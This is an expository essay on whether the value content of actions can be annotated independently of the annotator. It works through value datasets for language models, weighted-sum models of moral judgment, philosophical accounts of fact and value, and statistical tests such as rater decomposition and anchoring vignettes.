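# Whether the value content of an action can be annotated independently of whose values are applied

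## The assumption that scores are shared and only weights are personal

In value annotation, a person or program, called the annotator, records which values an action promotes or violates. Computer scientists use value annotation to find out what a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to write its own) tends to favour, and to build software that respects its users' values. They often take their lists of values from psychology.

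A typical collection is DailyDilemmas, which *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses to compare models. It contains 1,360 ethical dilemmas from ordinary life and 301 distinct values. Each dilemma offers two actions, each labelled with a set of values. In one, Emma must decide whether to make her health status public. Disclosure carries the labels honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, while keeping quiet carries self, independence and privacy. When a model chooses disclosure, the researchers infer that it prefers the first set to the second. The sets stay the same whichever model answers. The data assign love only to disclosure, even though someone might think that Emma keeps quiet out of love, to spare her parents the worry.

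More recent instructions for annotators are similar. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a language model receives a situation with the benefits and drawbacks of two options and must name the single core value behind each option. The instructions in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) allow one to three values per option, chosen from a fixed list of 16 and ordered by importance. Both papers treat the answer as a property of the option that doesn't depend on who is judging it.

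A value dimension is a respect in which people judge actions, such as fairness, care or loyalty. An action's score on a dimension is the degree to which the action promotes or violates it, and a label like "honesty" is a crude score that can only be present or absent. A person's weight for a dimension is how much she lets it count in her verdict, which is her overall judgment of the action across all dimensions. The separation assumption is that scores are the same for all observers and only weights differ.

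Scores and weights are easy to confuse in practice. An instruction to list values "by importance" could mean by how strongly the option expresses each value (scores) or by how much each value matters (weights). *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* breaks ties by which value most directly motivates the option, so its ranking seems meant to reflect scores.

### Where the dimensions come from

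Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and fellow psychologists developed from 2004 on, holds that cultures build their moralities on a small set of intuitions available to everyone. The original version had five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) divides fairness into equality and proportionality. A questionnaire measures how far a person endorses each foundation, and its best-known use is to explain political disagreement. *When Morality Opposes Justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) proposed as a first approximation that American-style liberals build on care and fairness while conservatives build on all five, so that justice makes up half of the moral world for liberals and a fifth of it for conservatives. The four studies in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) supported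 the general pattern, with conservatives drawing on the five more evenly. In the terms used above, liberals and conservatives differ in the weights they give the foundations.

The other usual source is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement are compatible and opposites such as stimulation and tradition tend to conflict. Samples from 67 nations support the arrangement. On this account, people share the same circle but differ in how much importance they attach to each value. Schwartz (2022) adds in *Understanding values* that almost any behaviour bears on more than one value, and that the trade-off among competing values guides what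 people do.

One of Schwartz's own examples fits the separation assumption. More than 35,000 respondents to a European survey said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Respondents who stressed tradition and conformity agreed less, and those who stressed universalism and hedonism agreed more. Schwartz explains the pattern by how much priority people give each value. This explanation assumes that everybody sees the same conflict between this freedom and tradition, and that people differ in how much they think tradition should count. That may well be right for this question, but the correlation alone does not establish it, because a person could also prize tradition and see no threat to it in this freedom.

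Neither theory claims that each concrete action has a fixed score. Schwartz holds that values are abstract goals that transcend specific actions. The separation assumption comes in at the next step, when someone labels a particular action with a dimension from one of these lists.

### The weighted sum

Many models of moral judgment put scores and weights together by multiplying and adding. For a person i and an action a, with k running over the value dimensions:

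verdict_i(a) = Σ_k w_ik × s_k(a)

The weight w_ik carries the person's index i. The score s_k(a) does not, so the formula has room for only one answer to the question of how fair an action is. The rival view puts the index on both:

verdict_i(a) = Σ_k w_ik × s_ik(a)

Under the second formula, Emma's sister can score her silence as loving while her doctor scores it as cold, and the two may disagree about what Emma should do even if they give love the same weight. The first formula is the special case of the second in which everyone's scores are the same.

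The two differ in the subscript i on the score. Whether people add the scores is a separate question. Someone could hold that people combine scores in a more complicated way, for instance by refusing any action that falls below a minimum on care, and still think that the scores are shared.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) aim to build software that learns people's values by observing their choices. In one example, a driver can reach the same destination by a short trip through a congested city centre or a highway trip that takes slightly longer but burns much less fuel. They score efficiency as time lost and sustainability as fuel used. Both are undesirable, so the scores are negative and a number closer to zero is better. Their driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability.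 The last column of the table adds a second driver, who is not in their paper and who gives efficiency four times the weight of sustainability.

| Route | Efficiency score | Sustainability score | Verdict with weights 2 and 1 | Verdict with weights 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.2 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −9.6 |

The first driver cares most about efficiency, and the city centre is the more efficient route, but she takes the highway because the large saving in fuel makes up for the small loss of time. The second driver takes the city centre. The preferred route changes when efficiency is weighted about 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability. The drivers choose differently even though they give the routes exactly the same scores, and under the separation assumption, moral disagreement in general works this way.

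The example also shows that a weight has meaning only relative to a given set of scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result changes with the units of measurement. If travel time were measured in units half as large, every efficiency score would double. The driver with weights 2 and 1 would then get −9.2 for the city centre and −9.6 for the highway, and would switch to the city centre without having changed her mind about anything.

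### How its users defend it

The engineers use the term "grounding" for the function that gives each action its scores. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explicitly assume a common grounding, meaning that all agents understand the values similarly enough for one consensus function to represent them acceptably. They add that this need not hold. In their example, fairness may favour balanced give and take in one context and an equal distribution of workload in another. In their conclusions, they acknowledge that the assumption is not valid for some heterogeneous societies, such as multicultural ones.

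They offer two reasons for making the assumption anyway. First, they argue that societies do agree in certain contexts on what a value amounts to, citing autonomy and beneficence in medicine. The second reason is practical, since people can be compared if their weights all rest on the same scores.

The appeal to medicine is some evidence that scores are shared, but medicine already has a shared professional vocabulary, and it is unclear how far the evidence applies to a quarrel between neighbours. The practical reason explains why an engineer would want common scores, since a weight of 2 on one person's scale and a weight of 4 on another's may describe the same driver, but it gives no evidence that a common scale exists.

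The experiments do not settle the matter either, and the paper does not claim that they do, since both test cases are simulations. In the one based on Shanghai's road network, ten simulated drivers differ only in the weights they give to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program predicted the preferences of all ten with at least 95 per cent accuracy, but it estimated their weights less accurately. For a driver whose true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so quite different weights lead to nearly the same trips. Choices can therefore leave the weights uncertain even when the scores are shared by design.

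A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the rival formula because it starts by giving each agent an individual grounding, which is a score specific to that person. It then assumes a near-consensus on what values mean, so that a single social grounding fits all the individual ones well, and defines a measure of that fit. It assumes no such consensus on weights, citing the World Values Survey, in which people from different countries hold diverging opinions. An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), uses the same reasoning. But opinions would also diverge if people scored the same things differently, so attributing the disagreement to weights is a modelling choice rather than a finding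 of the survey.

### Eleven hours and a hundred dollars

Travel time and fuel are about the most favourable cases for this assumption, since a clock and a gauge can measure them. Fairness is a better test because no instrument measures it. Economist James Konow's *Is Fairness in the Eye of the Beholder?*, Konow (2006), includes this survey question: Adam and Bill spent a weekend stuffing envelopes. Adam worked 8 hours and Bill worked 3, and the job pays $100 in total. How much should each receive?

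In Konow's question the hours are the only difference between the two men. Make Bill the poorer of them, and there are at least three ways to divide the money:

- Equal shares give each man $50.
- Shares by hours give Adam about $73 and Bill about $27.
- Shares by need give Bill the larger part, say $60, and leave Adam $40.

Each of these splits follows a standard, meaning one specific reading of a value dimension, and a person could defend any of the three as the fair one. The fairness score of the equal split therefore depends on which standard the scorer applies. Someone who reads fairness as equal shares will give it the top score, while someone who reads fairness as pay by hours will say that it takes about $23 from Adam and gives it to Bill.

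A defender of separation could reply that perhaps everybody can see that pay by hours is the fairest division, and those who prefer another one simply let kindness to Bill outweigh fairness. In an invented example, two judges, Carol and Dan, both give the split by hours 3 for fairness and 1 for care, and the equal split 1 for fairness and 2 for care. Carol weights fairness at 2 and care at 1, so the split by hours wins 7 to 4. Dan weights fairness at 1 and care at 3, so the equal split wins 7 to 6. Since their scores are the same, their different weights explain the disagreement.

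But the rival formula explains it just as well. If Dan has the same weights as Carol and the same scores for care, but thinks the equal split is fair, scoring it 3 for fairness, and the split by hours unfair, scoring it 1, he favours the equal split by 8 to 3, so his verdict is the same as before. On the first account Dan knowingly accepts some unfairness for Bill's sake, whereas on the second he believes he is being fair.

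Questionnaires about values may not detect this difference. In one item from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, as reported in *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self*, people rate how relevant "whether or not someone acted unfairly" is to their judgments of right and wrong. Carol and the second Dan can both answer "extremely relevant", because the item measures how much unfairness matters to them but not what they would call unfair.

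### Four premises

The separation assumption is really several claims, and it helps to take them one at a time.

1. The name of a value dimension means the same to everyone. When Carol and Dan say "fair", they have the same standard in mind.
2. The facts of the action fix its score. Given the hours, the pay and Bill's poverty, nothing remains open about how fair or how caring a division is.
3. An annotator can read the score without drawing on his own values. Someone who admires hard work and someone who worries about the poor will write down the same number.
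4. The disagreement left in verdicts comes from weights. If Carol and Dan still want different divisions, one of them lets some dimension count for more than the other does.

These premises can fail separately. Suppose everyone agrees that care means attention to a person's needs. The facts about Bill's income may still not settle whether he is poor enough for $27 to count as neglect, in which case the second premise fails and the first holds. If the score is definite, but an annotator who has been poor notices Bill's situation and another overlooks it, only the third premise fails. The fourth can fail even if the other three are true, because Carol and Dan may share every score and weight but combine them by different rules. For example, Dan might refuse on principle to let anyone go home with less than $40.

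A team that wants only to record how its own annotators see a set of dilemmas needs none of the premises. DailyDilemmas needs the first three because it attaches one set of values to each action for every reader. A researcher needs all four to treat a choice as a preference for one set of values over another, as *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* does with Emma's disclosure.

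## What it means for a score to be independent of the observer

Under the first three premises, a score does not depend on who gives it. But "independent of the observer" can mean at least four things, and a score may be independent in one sense but not another. The equal split of the envelope money, $50 each for Adam and Bill, is enough to distinguish these senses.

Observer independence can mean that the score doesn't depend on who the annotator is. Carol, Dan and a stranger would all give the case the same fairness score. The equal split fails this test if nobody defines fairness, because Carol scores it by hours and Dan by equal shares.

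Independence can also mean that the score does not depend on what the annotator endorses. Carol may think equal shares are a foolish way to pay people and still see that the $50 split meets that standard perfectly, just as a meat-eater can tell whether a soup is vegetarian. The equal split's score is independent in this sense, provided that someone tells Carol which standard to apply.

A far stronger claim is that the score doesn't depend on any evaluative standpoint at all. Adam's 8 hours are such a fact, since they would be 8 hours even if nobody had ever cared how people divide money. It is much less clear that the equal split would still be unfair to him.

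Finally, a score can be independent of the observer once somebody names the standard. If the standard is pay by hours, we score the equal split by how far it departs from that, and anyone who does the sum will find that it gives Adam $23 too little. J. L. Mackie (1977) argued in *Ethics* that there are no objective values, but he accepted this point. Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, quotes him as holding that if a standard is determinate enough, how well a thing measures up to it is "an objective matter". Pay by hours meets this condition, but the need standard, which gave Bill "say $60", does not until someone states how to convert poverty into dollars.

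### Anaemic and unfair

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel made a well-known attempt to separate scoring from approving in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He was answering critics who held that nobody can describe human conduct without evaluating it. One of them, Leo Strauss, had pointed out that under a ban on value judgments a sociologist could list what guards did in a concentration camp but could not call it cruel. Nagel replied that the term "value judgment" covers both characterizing judgments, which estimate how far a commonly recognized and more or less clearly defined condition is present in a given case, and appraising judgments, which express approval or disapproval.

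His example is anaemia. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal and is worse at keeping its body temperature steady. To decide whether an animal is anaemic, an investigator compares what she knows about it with a standard condition. This takes judgment, because the normal number of cells varies with age and altitude and the definition is not exact. But she need not think that anaemia is bad. If she then deplores the animal's state, she is appraising it, and she can do that consistently only if she can establish separately that the animal is anaemic.

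In Nagel's terms, a score in value annotation looks like a characterizing judgment and a verdict looks like an appraising one. Nagel conceded that words such as "cruel", "mercenary" and "deceitful" usually both characterize and appraise, and that the two are often hard to separate. He considered this a practical difficulty that physicists share, since calling a pump inefficient also expresses disapproval of it.

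"Unfair" and "anaemic" both have borderline cases, but people can also disagree about which of two divisions is fairer. Two vets who disagree about a borderline dog still agree that it would be more anaemic with fewer red cells. If we start from pay by hours and move money to Bill until the shares are equal, Carol thinks the division gets less fair and Dan thinks it gets fairer. Nagel's definition requires a commonly recognized condition, and a fair division doesn't meet that requirement until somebody chooses hours, equal shares or need as the standard. Scoring it then works much as it does for the dog. Somebody chose the standard for anaemia too, but hardly anyone wants a rival definition of it, whereas people often defend rival definitions of fairness.

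The sociologist Karl Mannheim proposed that social scientists could achieve a "relational" kind of objectivity by stating the perspective from which they reached their conclusions. Nagel replied that this is ordinary objectivity, because a physicist who reports the speed of light in water also names the units, the procedure and the conditions. By the same reasoning, "$23 short, measured by hours", which names its standard, is an objective score. Carol and Dan can both accept it and still disagree about whether it measures fairness.

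### Scoring a standard one rejects

An annotator's values can affect the work before any scoring begins. According to Nagel, the sociologist Max Weber held that a researcher's values determine which small part of reality seems worth studying (value-relevance). Weber also held that researchers must then understand the values of the people they study without approving or disapproving of them (value-freedom).

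Whoever wrote the envelope story chose to mention hours and perhaps to leave out that Bill folds more neatly. Nagel saw no threat in such choices, because a physiologist who studies body temperature has also picked a topic that interests him. He is right that the choice of topic doesn't make any single score false, but it does limit what a set of scores can show. If a list of dimensions includes fairness but not care, every score may be correct and the list may still have no place to record what Bill's poverty calls for.

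Value-freedom requires reporting what other people commend without endorsing it, which people do all the time. The philosopher R. M. Hare called this the inverted-commas use of moral words such as "good" and "ought" in *The Language of Morals* (1952). Carol can say that giving Bill $50 was "fair" and mean only that her neighbours count it as fair. The truth of her statement does not depend on what she thinks of her neighbours, although philosophers dispute whether someone who does not share a moral concept at all could apply it to new cases.

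A score that reports how the neighbours use the word "fair" is a statement about the neighbours. Dan's friends call the equal split between Adam and Bill "fair" and Carol's colleagues do not, so an annotator has to guess whose usage to report unless the instructions specify it. If one annotator reports his own standard and the next reports his town's, their scores will differ for reasons that have nothing to do with Adam and Bill.

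### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality pass from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take from this the principle that purely factual premises never entail an "ought". The hours, the pay and Bill's poverty therefore don't entail anything about who ought to get what. If we add the premise that people ought to receive pay in proportion to their hours, it follows that Adam ought to get about $73, but that premise already contains an "ought".

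Hume's gap lies between the facts and Carol's verdict that the employer should pay by hours. A score with a named standard does not have to cross that gap, because the $23 follows from the hours and some arithmetic. This may be part of the separation assumption's appeal. In the weighted sum, everything factual can go into the scores and everything normative into the weights, so the formula seems to avoid deriving values from facts.

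That works only if the scores contain no "ought". Dupré writes in *Fact and Value* that the great advantage of ordinary evaluative language is that it provides reasons for action. If calling the equal split unfair already gives the employer a reason to change it, the fairness score contains an "ought", and the gap between "is" and "ought" comes one step earlier, between the hours and the score.

Evidence can still bear on values despite the gap. Anderson argues in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* that observations support scientific theories even though the theories do not follow deductively from them. Similarly, learning how Bill lives on his wages could give Carol a good reason to revise her idea of fairness without proving it wrong.

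### Colours and the normal observer

Hume also thought that nobody who inspects a vicious act will find the vice in it. It "entirely escapes you", in the words that Mackie quotes, until you look into your own breast. Hume went on to compare vice and virtue with colours and sounds, and later philosophers built a theory on the comparison. A property is response-dependent if an explanation of what it is has to mention the responses of observers. For colour, a simple version runs:

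x is red if and only if x would look red to normal observers in normal light.

The definition of redness mentions observers, so redness is not entirely independent of them. But a tomato stays red in a closed drawer, a colour-blind man who calls it brown is mistaken, and all normal observers give the same answer. *Red, Riotous and Wrong* (McCauley, 2007) quotes the philosopher John McDowell, who holds that colours are "not brutely there" but are there independently of any particular experience of them. If fairness worked like this, a fairness score would depend on a human point of view but would still be the same for every normal annotator, which is all the separation assumption requires.

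Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, similarly defines a thing as a value if and only if we would value it under ideal conditions. People can be wrong about value on this theory, since their present attitudes may differ from those they would have under ideal conditions. Lewis lists "Who are 'we'?" among the questions that the definition raises, and this question is awkward for fairness. Suppose that Carol and Dan are both calm and fully informed, and that she still objects to the equal split while he does not. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, treats this failure to converge as a recurring problem for such theories. When people disagree about the colour of a tomato, we have a reason to discount a colour-blind man's answer without first assuming what colour it is, because he cannot tell apart things that others can. We have no such reason to discount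 Dan's answer, because he sees the same hours, dollars and poverty as Carol.

McDowell's own account departs from the colour model on an important point. In *Response to Dan López de Sa* (2006), he insists that colours elicit responses whereas values merit them. Responses can fade with repetition. The philosopher Elijah Millgram, whose objection McCauley discusses, observes that a joke is no longer funny at the hundredth telling. If wrongness were only a matter of the outrage people feel, the hundredth massacre would hardly be wrong. McCauley answers that a virtuous person would still respond with outrage, because the massacre merits it. That keeps the score constant, but deciding who is virtuous and what an act merits takes a value judgment, whereas an optician can identify normal observers of colour without judging anyone's character. The analogy also no longer guarantees agreement, since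 McDowell accepts that a person can be right about a moral question and fail to persuade someone who is not to blame for missing the point.

### Claims that mix fact and value

Scientists who study well-being face the same choice of standard. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls a claim mixed if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. One of her examples is the claim that long commutes go with lower well-being. A clock can measure the commute, but to measure well-being a psychologist must decide whether it consists in pleasant feelings, life satisfaction or functioning well.

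Whether money makes people better off can depend on the definition of "better off". Alexandrova cites a 2010 article in which Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, though later studies have disputed the second half of that finding. "Managers who know their staff divide pay more fairly" would be a mixed claim about fairness.

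Nagel's distinction suggests rewriting such claims as conditionals, such as "if fairness is pay by hours, then managers who know their staff divide pay more fairly." Alexandrova rejects this remedy because somebody still has to choose the definition that follows the "if". A researcher could borrow the community's own definition, but members of a community disagree about it. The researcher could try every definition, but there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God. The researcher could also leave the choice to philosophers, but Alexandrova objects that this would waste what scientists have learned, since developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what institutions do to orphans.

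Endless definitions are less of a worry for a single case of fairness. An annotator who knows three standards that people apply to the envelopes can report a score for each, though choosing those three is again partly a judgment about which standards deserve attention.

Alexandrova proposes making the choice of values open to scrutiny, so that a community has reason to trust the results. Researchers should state the value judgments behind their measures and check whether a finding holds under the competing definitions. If it does not, they should put the choice to a deliberating group that includes scholars, the researchers themselves, the officials who will use the findings and a representative sample of the people affected. In the envelope example, the check is enough to settle some cases, such as a division that gives Adam $90, which is too generous to him by hours, by equal shares and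 by need. The $50 split would have to go to the group because the definitions disagree about it.

A fair objection is that such a group chooses the standard rather than discovering it. If it adopts pay by hours by 60 votes to 40, every annotator can apply the rule the same way, but the 40 have not changed their minds about what is fair. Alexandrova claims only that the outcome has some legitimacy and deserves trust at least from people whom the group has heard and whose views are admissible in a democracy. Deciding which views are admissible requires another value judgment.

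Her model is a consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012, and it has a related weakness. The office settled the experts' disagreement largely by including as many items as it could, among them happiness and life expectancy. Listing both does not settle which should count for more when they diverge. An employer with $100 to divide may need only legitimacy, but legitimacy is not evidence that people already share their scores.

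### When everyone agrees, and when nobody does

Even unanimous agreement among annotators would not show that a score is independent of the observer in every sense. Mackie writes that "intersubjectivity is not objectivity", since everybody could value the same thing even if valuing were just something people do. Unanimity can also rest on a mistake. Nagel recalls the once fashionable view that people in "primitive" societies reason by a different logic from Westerners, which scholars later gave up because it was wrong about how those people think. Annotators who held that view might all have given a foreign ritual the same low score for rationality, and the high agreement statistic would have reflected their shared prejudice.

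Independence also does not require agreement. Nagel notes that a red-cell count gives the number of cells in a unit of blood, not the body's total supply. Two vets with the same count can therefore disagree about whether a dog's supply has fallen, even though there is a fact of the matter.

The same can happen with the envelopes if nobody kept a record of the weekend. Suppose Carol and Dan now both take fairness to mean pay by hours, but Carol believes Adam worked 8 hours and Dan believes he worked 6. Carol calculates that the equal split costs Adam $23, Dan calculates $17, and they cannot both be right. Someone who wants the true score will treat the wrong figure as an error, but someone who wants to explain Dan's verdict needs the figure Dan believes. So even a factual score needs the index i when people disagree about the facts.

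## How to tell a difference in scores from a difference in weights

The obvious way to find out whether people share their scores is to collect their verdicts and work backwards. This often fails, because quite different scores and weights can lead to the same verdicts. Take the first account of Dan's reasoning, in which he shares Carol's scores but cares more about kindness to Bill. Suppose we double all his fairness scores and halve his fairness weight:

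| | Split by hours | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Dan as before | 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6 | 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 |
| Fairness scores doubled, fairness weight halved | ½ × 6 + 3 × 1 = 6 | ½ × 2 + 3 × 2 = 7 |

Neither verdict changes. The same is true if Dan's weight w is divided by any positive number c and his scores s are multiplied by c, because (w ÷ c) × (c × s) = w × s. Someone who knows only Dan's verdicts can't tell whether he sees small differences in fairness and cares about them a good deal, or sees differences twice as large and cares half as much. Adding a constant to all his fairness scores wouldn't affect his choices either, since it shifts every verdict by the same amount.

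Making each person's weights add up to 1 does not solve the problem. Dan's weights would be 0.25 and 0.75 in the first row and about 0.14 and 0.86 in the second, yet he chooses the same division in both. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from behaviour, faces a general form of this difficulty because many sets of goals can explain the same behaviour. If rescaling removes a difference, it was only a difference of units and is no evidence against shared scores. But a researcher who reports that one group gives fairness more weight than another does has already assumed a common unit.

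Verdicts can sometimes rule out a particular set of shared scores. Suppose an annotator scores giving Adam $90 lower than splitting the money by hours, on both fairness and care. No positive weights can then put the $90 split ahead. A judge who adds up weighted scores and still prefers it must score the splits differently or care about something missing from the list.

### An order that no weight can reverse

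Ratings on a single dimension are more informative. Judge A rates the fairness of equal shares at 9, shares by hours at 4 and shares by need at 3. Judge B rates the same three divisions at 3, 9 and 4. If the judges had the same underlying scores and differed only in the weight they gave fairness, each judge's ratings would be those scores multiplied by a positive number, which would not change their order. Marking strictly or generously would not change the order either. But A ranks equal shares first and B ranks them last, so their underlying scores must differ.

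A negative weight would reverse a judge's ranking, but it would mean that the judge prefers unfairness. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues exclude such people from their model, in which a person can be indifferent to a value but not opposed to it. A negative weight could not explain the difference between A and B anyway, because it would reverse every comparison, and they agree that shares by hours are fairer than shares by need.

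The reversal could still have another explanation. A might have misread the question, or might believe that the two men worked the same hours. The judges might also have given their overall verdicts when asked about fairness. If Carol and the first Dan had both reported their overall verdicts as fairness scores, their different weights would have produced a reversal that looked like a difference in scores. A researcher can reduce this risk by making Adam and Bill equally well off, so that kindness to the poorer man gives nobody a reason to prefer the equal split.

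### A private dimension for every judge

A defender of shared scores can accommodate even Judges A and B by adding dimensions. One dimension could be "fairness as A sees it", on which the three divisions score 9, 4 and 3, and another "fairness as B sees it", on which they score 3, 9 and 4. Everybody can accept both sets of scores. A gives the first dimension a weight of 1 and the second 0, and B does the opposite. The formula then reproduces all six ratings with shared scores and personal weights.

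This works for any table of judgments, since we can add a dimension for each new judge. With many judges, we need fewer dimensions if we give each division its own, such as "being the equal split", which is 1 for the equal split and 0 for everything else. A's weight on it is 9 and B's is 3. Three such dimensions fit the ratings of a million judges without explaining any of them.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, prove a similar result for moral theories. They represent a theory by which properties matter in each situation and how sets of those properties outweigh one another. If any logically possible property may count, including "being option x in context K", every conceivable pattern of permissions and prohibitions has such a representation. They call representations that rely on properties like this gerrymandered, and conclude that one has to decide which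 properties are admissible before asking whether a representation exists.

The separation assumption can be tested only if researchers keep the dimensions few and fix them beforehand. With 100 judges, 50 actions and three dimensions, the model has 300 weights and 150 scores to fit 5,000 ratings, so it can fail to fit them. A stricter test is to estimate the scores from half the judges, then check whether the other half's ratings can be fitted by changing only the weights. Researchers can reasonably add dimensions by splitting fairness into several standards, provided they list those standards before seeing who disagrees.

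Even with a short list of dimensions, choices may not reveal which one matters. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, when the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup matters predicts the choice just as well. Separating the two explanations requires offering coffee in a blue cup. Similarly, if every fair division in a set of dilemmas is also the kind one, the choices can't show whether fairness or care matters.

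### What varies when ratings vary

Suppose that judges rate several actions on one dimension, and do so more than once. We can split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + rater-by-item interaction + occasion noise

The item effect is how far an action's average rating lies above or below the overall average. The rater effect is how generous a judge is across all actions. The interaction is what a particular judge makes of a particular action beyond those two effects, and occasion noise is whatever changes when the same judge rates the same action again. For Judges A and B, the calculation runs as follows:

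| Division | Judge A | Judge B | Average | A minus average | B minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 9 | 3 | 6 | +3 | −3 |
| Shares by hours | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Shares by need | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 0 | 0 |

Both judges average 5.33, so neither is stricter and there is no rater effect. The last two columns therefore contain only interaction and occasion noise, which account for three quarters of the variation in the six ratings (a sum of squares of 31 out of 41.3).

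Judge C, by contrast, rates the divisions 7, 2 and 1, with the same order and gaps as A but every rating two points lower. If the only labels were "fair" and "unfair", C might call a division unfair that A calls fair, because C sets a higher threshold. Such a disagreement is compatible with shared scores, and so is occasion noise. If A rates the divisions again next month and gives them 4, 9 and 3, we can infer little about A's idea of fairness from the first ratings. Only an interaction that persists when the judges repeat their ratings counts against shared scores.

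Some persistent interaction is also harmless. Judge D, who gives 7, 4.5 and 4, has the same order as A but uses only the middle of the scale, so D's gaps are half the size of A's. The calculation above would record part of this difference as interaction. Stretching D's scale removes it, but no stretching would turn B's scores into A's.

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) uses a similar division for professional judgments. Its level noise corresponds to the rater effect, and its pattern noise covers judges' differing responses to particular cases. In a 1977 survey cited in Econlib's review of the book, William Austin and Thomas Williams asked 47 judges to sentence the same offenders. For one burglary, the recommendations ran from 30 days in jail and a $100 fine to five years in prison. A single case can't show whether the judge who recommended five years is harsh in general or only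 on burglars. A sentence is also a verdict, so judges might differ over it while agreeing on how much harm the burglar did.

A court system that wants equal treatment would see all of this variation as a defect, but the stable pattern is the most interesting part for the question of shared scores. Generalizability theory, a method for dividing up the sources of variation in test results, allows for both views. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* describes how test designers count the interaction between persons and items as measurement error, while psychologists who study how people react to different situations use the same procedures to estimate an effect they care about. Averaging the fairness ratings of A and B would follow the test designers' approach and put shares by hours just ahead of equal shares, a ranking that neither judge holds.

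A stable interaction in verdicts is weaker evidence of a difference in scores, because different weights produce it too. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* reports an experiment in which people judged one man's action several times while the number of others interested in doing the same thing varied. Of the participants, 55 per cent always found the action acceptable and 18 per cent never did. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly at the point where it would become harmful if everyone interested went ahead. This pattern is systematic and can hardly be noise, but perhaps all the participants saw what would happen if everyone interested went ahead, and only the 27 per cent gave it any weight.

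### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers can correct for strict and lenient raters with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. Respondents also rated several characters who lack clean drinking water. Alison backs an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and is about to win. Moses cannot vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

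In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. King and colleagues then compared each respondent's self-rating with that person's ratings of the characters. This reversed the order of the two countries and showed that 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of Moses.

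The correction rests on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the answer categories in the same way for themselves and for the characters. Vignette equivalence means that everybody perceives a given character's situation alike, apart from random error. In their model, King and colleagues write how much say character j truly has as θ_j, with no index for the respondent. The shared score s_k(a) has no respondent index for the same reason. Anchoring vignettes therefore assume shared scores, so they cannot be used to show that scores are shared.

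Judges A and B show what happens when the presupposition is false. Suppose we use the equal split as the anchor. A gives it 9 and B gives it 3, so we conclude that B marks six points too low and add six points to all B's ratings. This raises B's rating for shares by hours to 15, on a scale that stops at 10. If we use shares by hours as the anchor instead, we conclude that B marks five points too high. In both cases we mistake a disagreement about fairness for a marking habit, and we need at least two anchors to notice the error.

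*Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) tested the assumptions on vignettes about pain, sleep, memory and other aspects of health. It used data from 52,388 people in ten countries, about a quarter of whom rated each set of five vignettes, and from a separate American survey of 4,528 people. In the ten countries, between 44 and 70 per cent of respondents ranked the vignettes in the expected order, depending on the aspect of health, even with ties counted as correct. The Americans, who had only three vignettes to rank, did so in 71 to 91 per cent of cases.

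Inattention could explain some of the misrankings, so the researchers also ran a stricter test, introduced in *Slipping anchor?*. They set the character in the worst health at zero and estimated how far away each group placed the others, letting each group have its own boundaries between "mild", "moderate" and so on. If people perceive the characters alike, which is called vignette equivalence, the distances should match. The researchers rejected vignette equivalence for every set of vignettes in both surveys. For pain, countries often differed by one to three standard deviations, far too much to be a trivial difference detected only because the sample was large.

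Response consistency did better. The category boundaries that the researchers estimated from the vignettes closely matched those they estimated from eye tests and timed walks, with exceptions such as vision in Russia. People seem to have applied words like "mild" fairly consistently while disagreeing about the cases.

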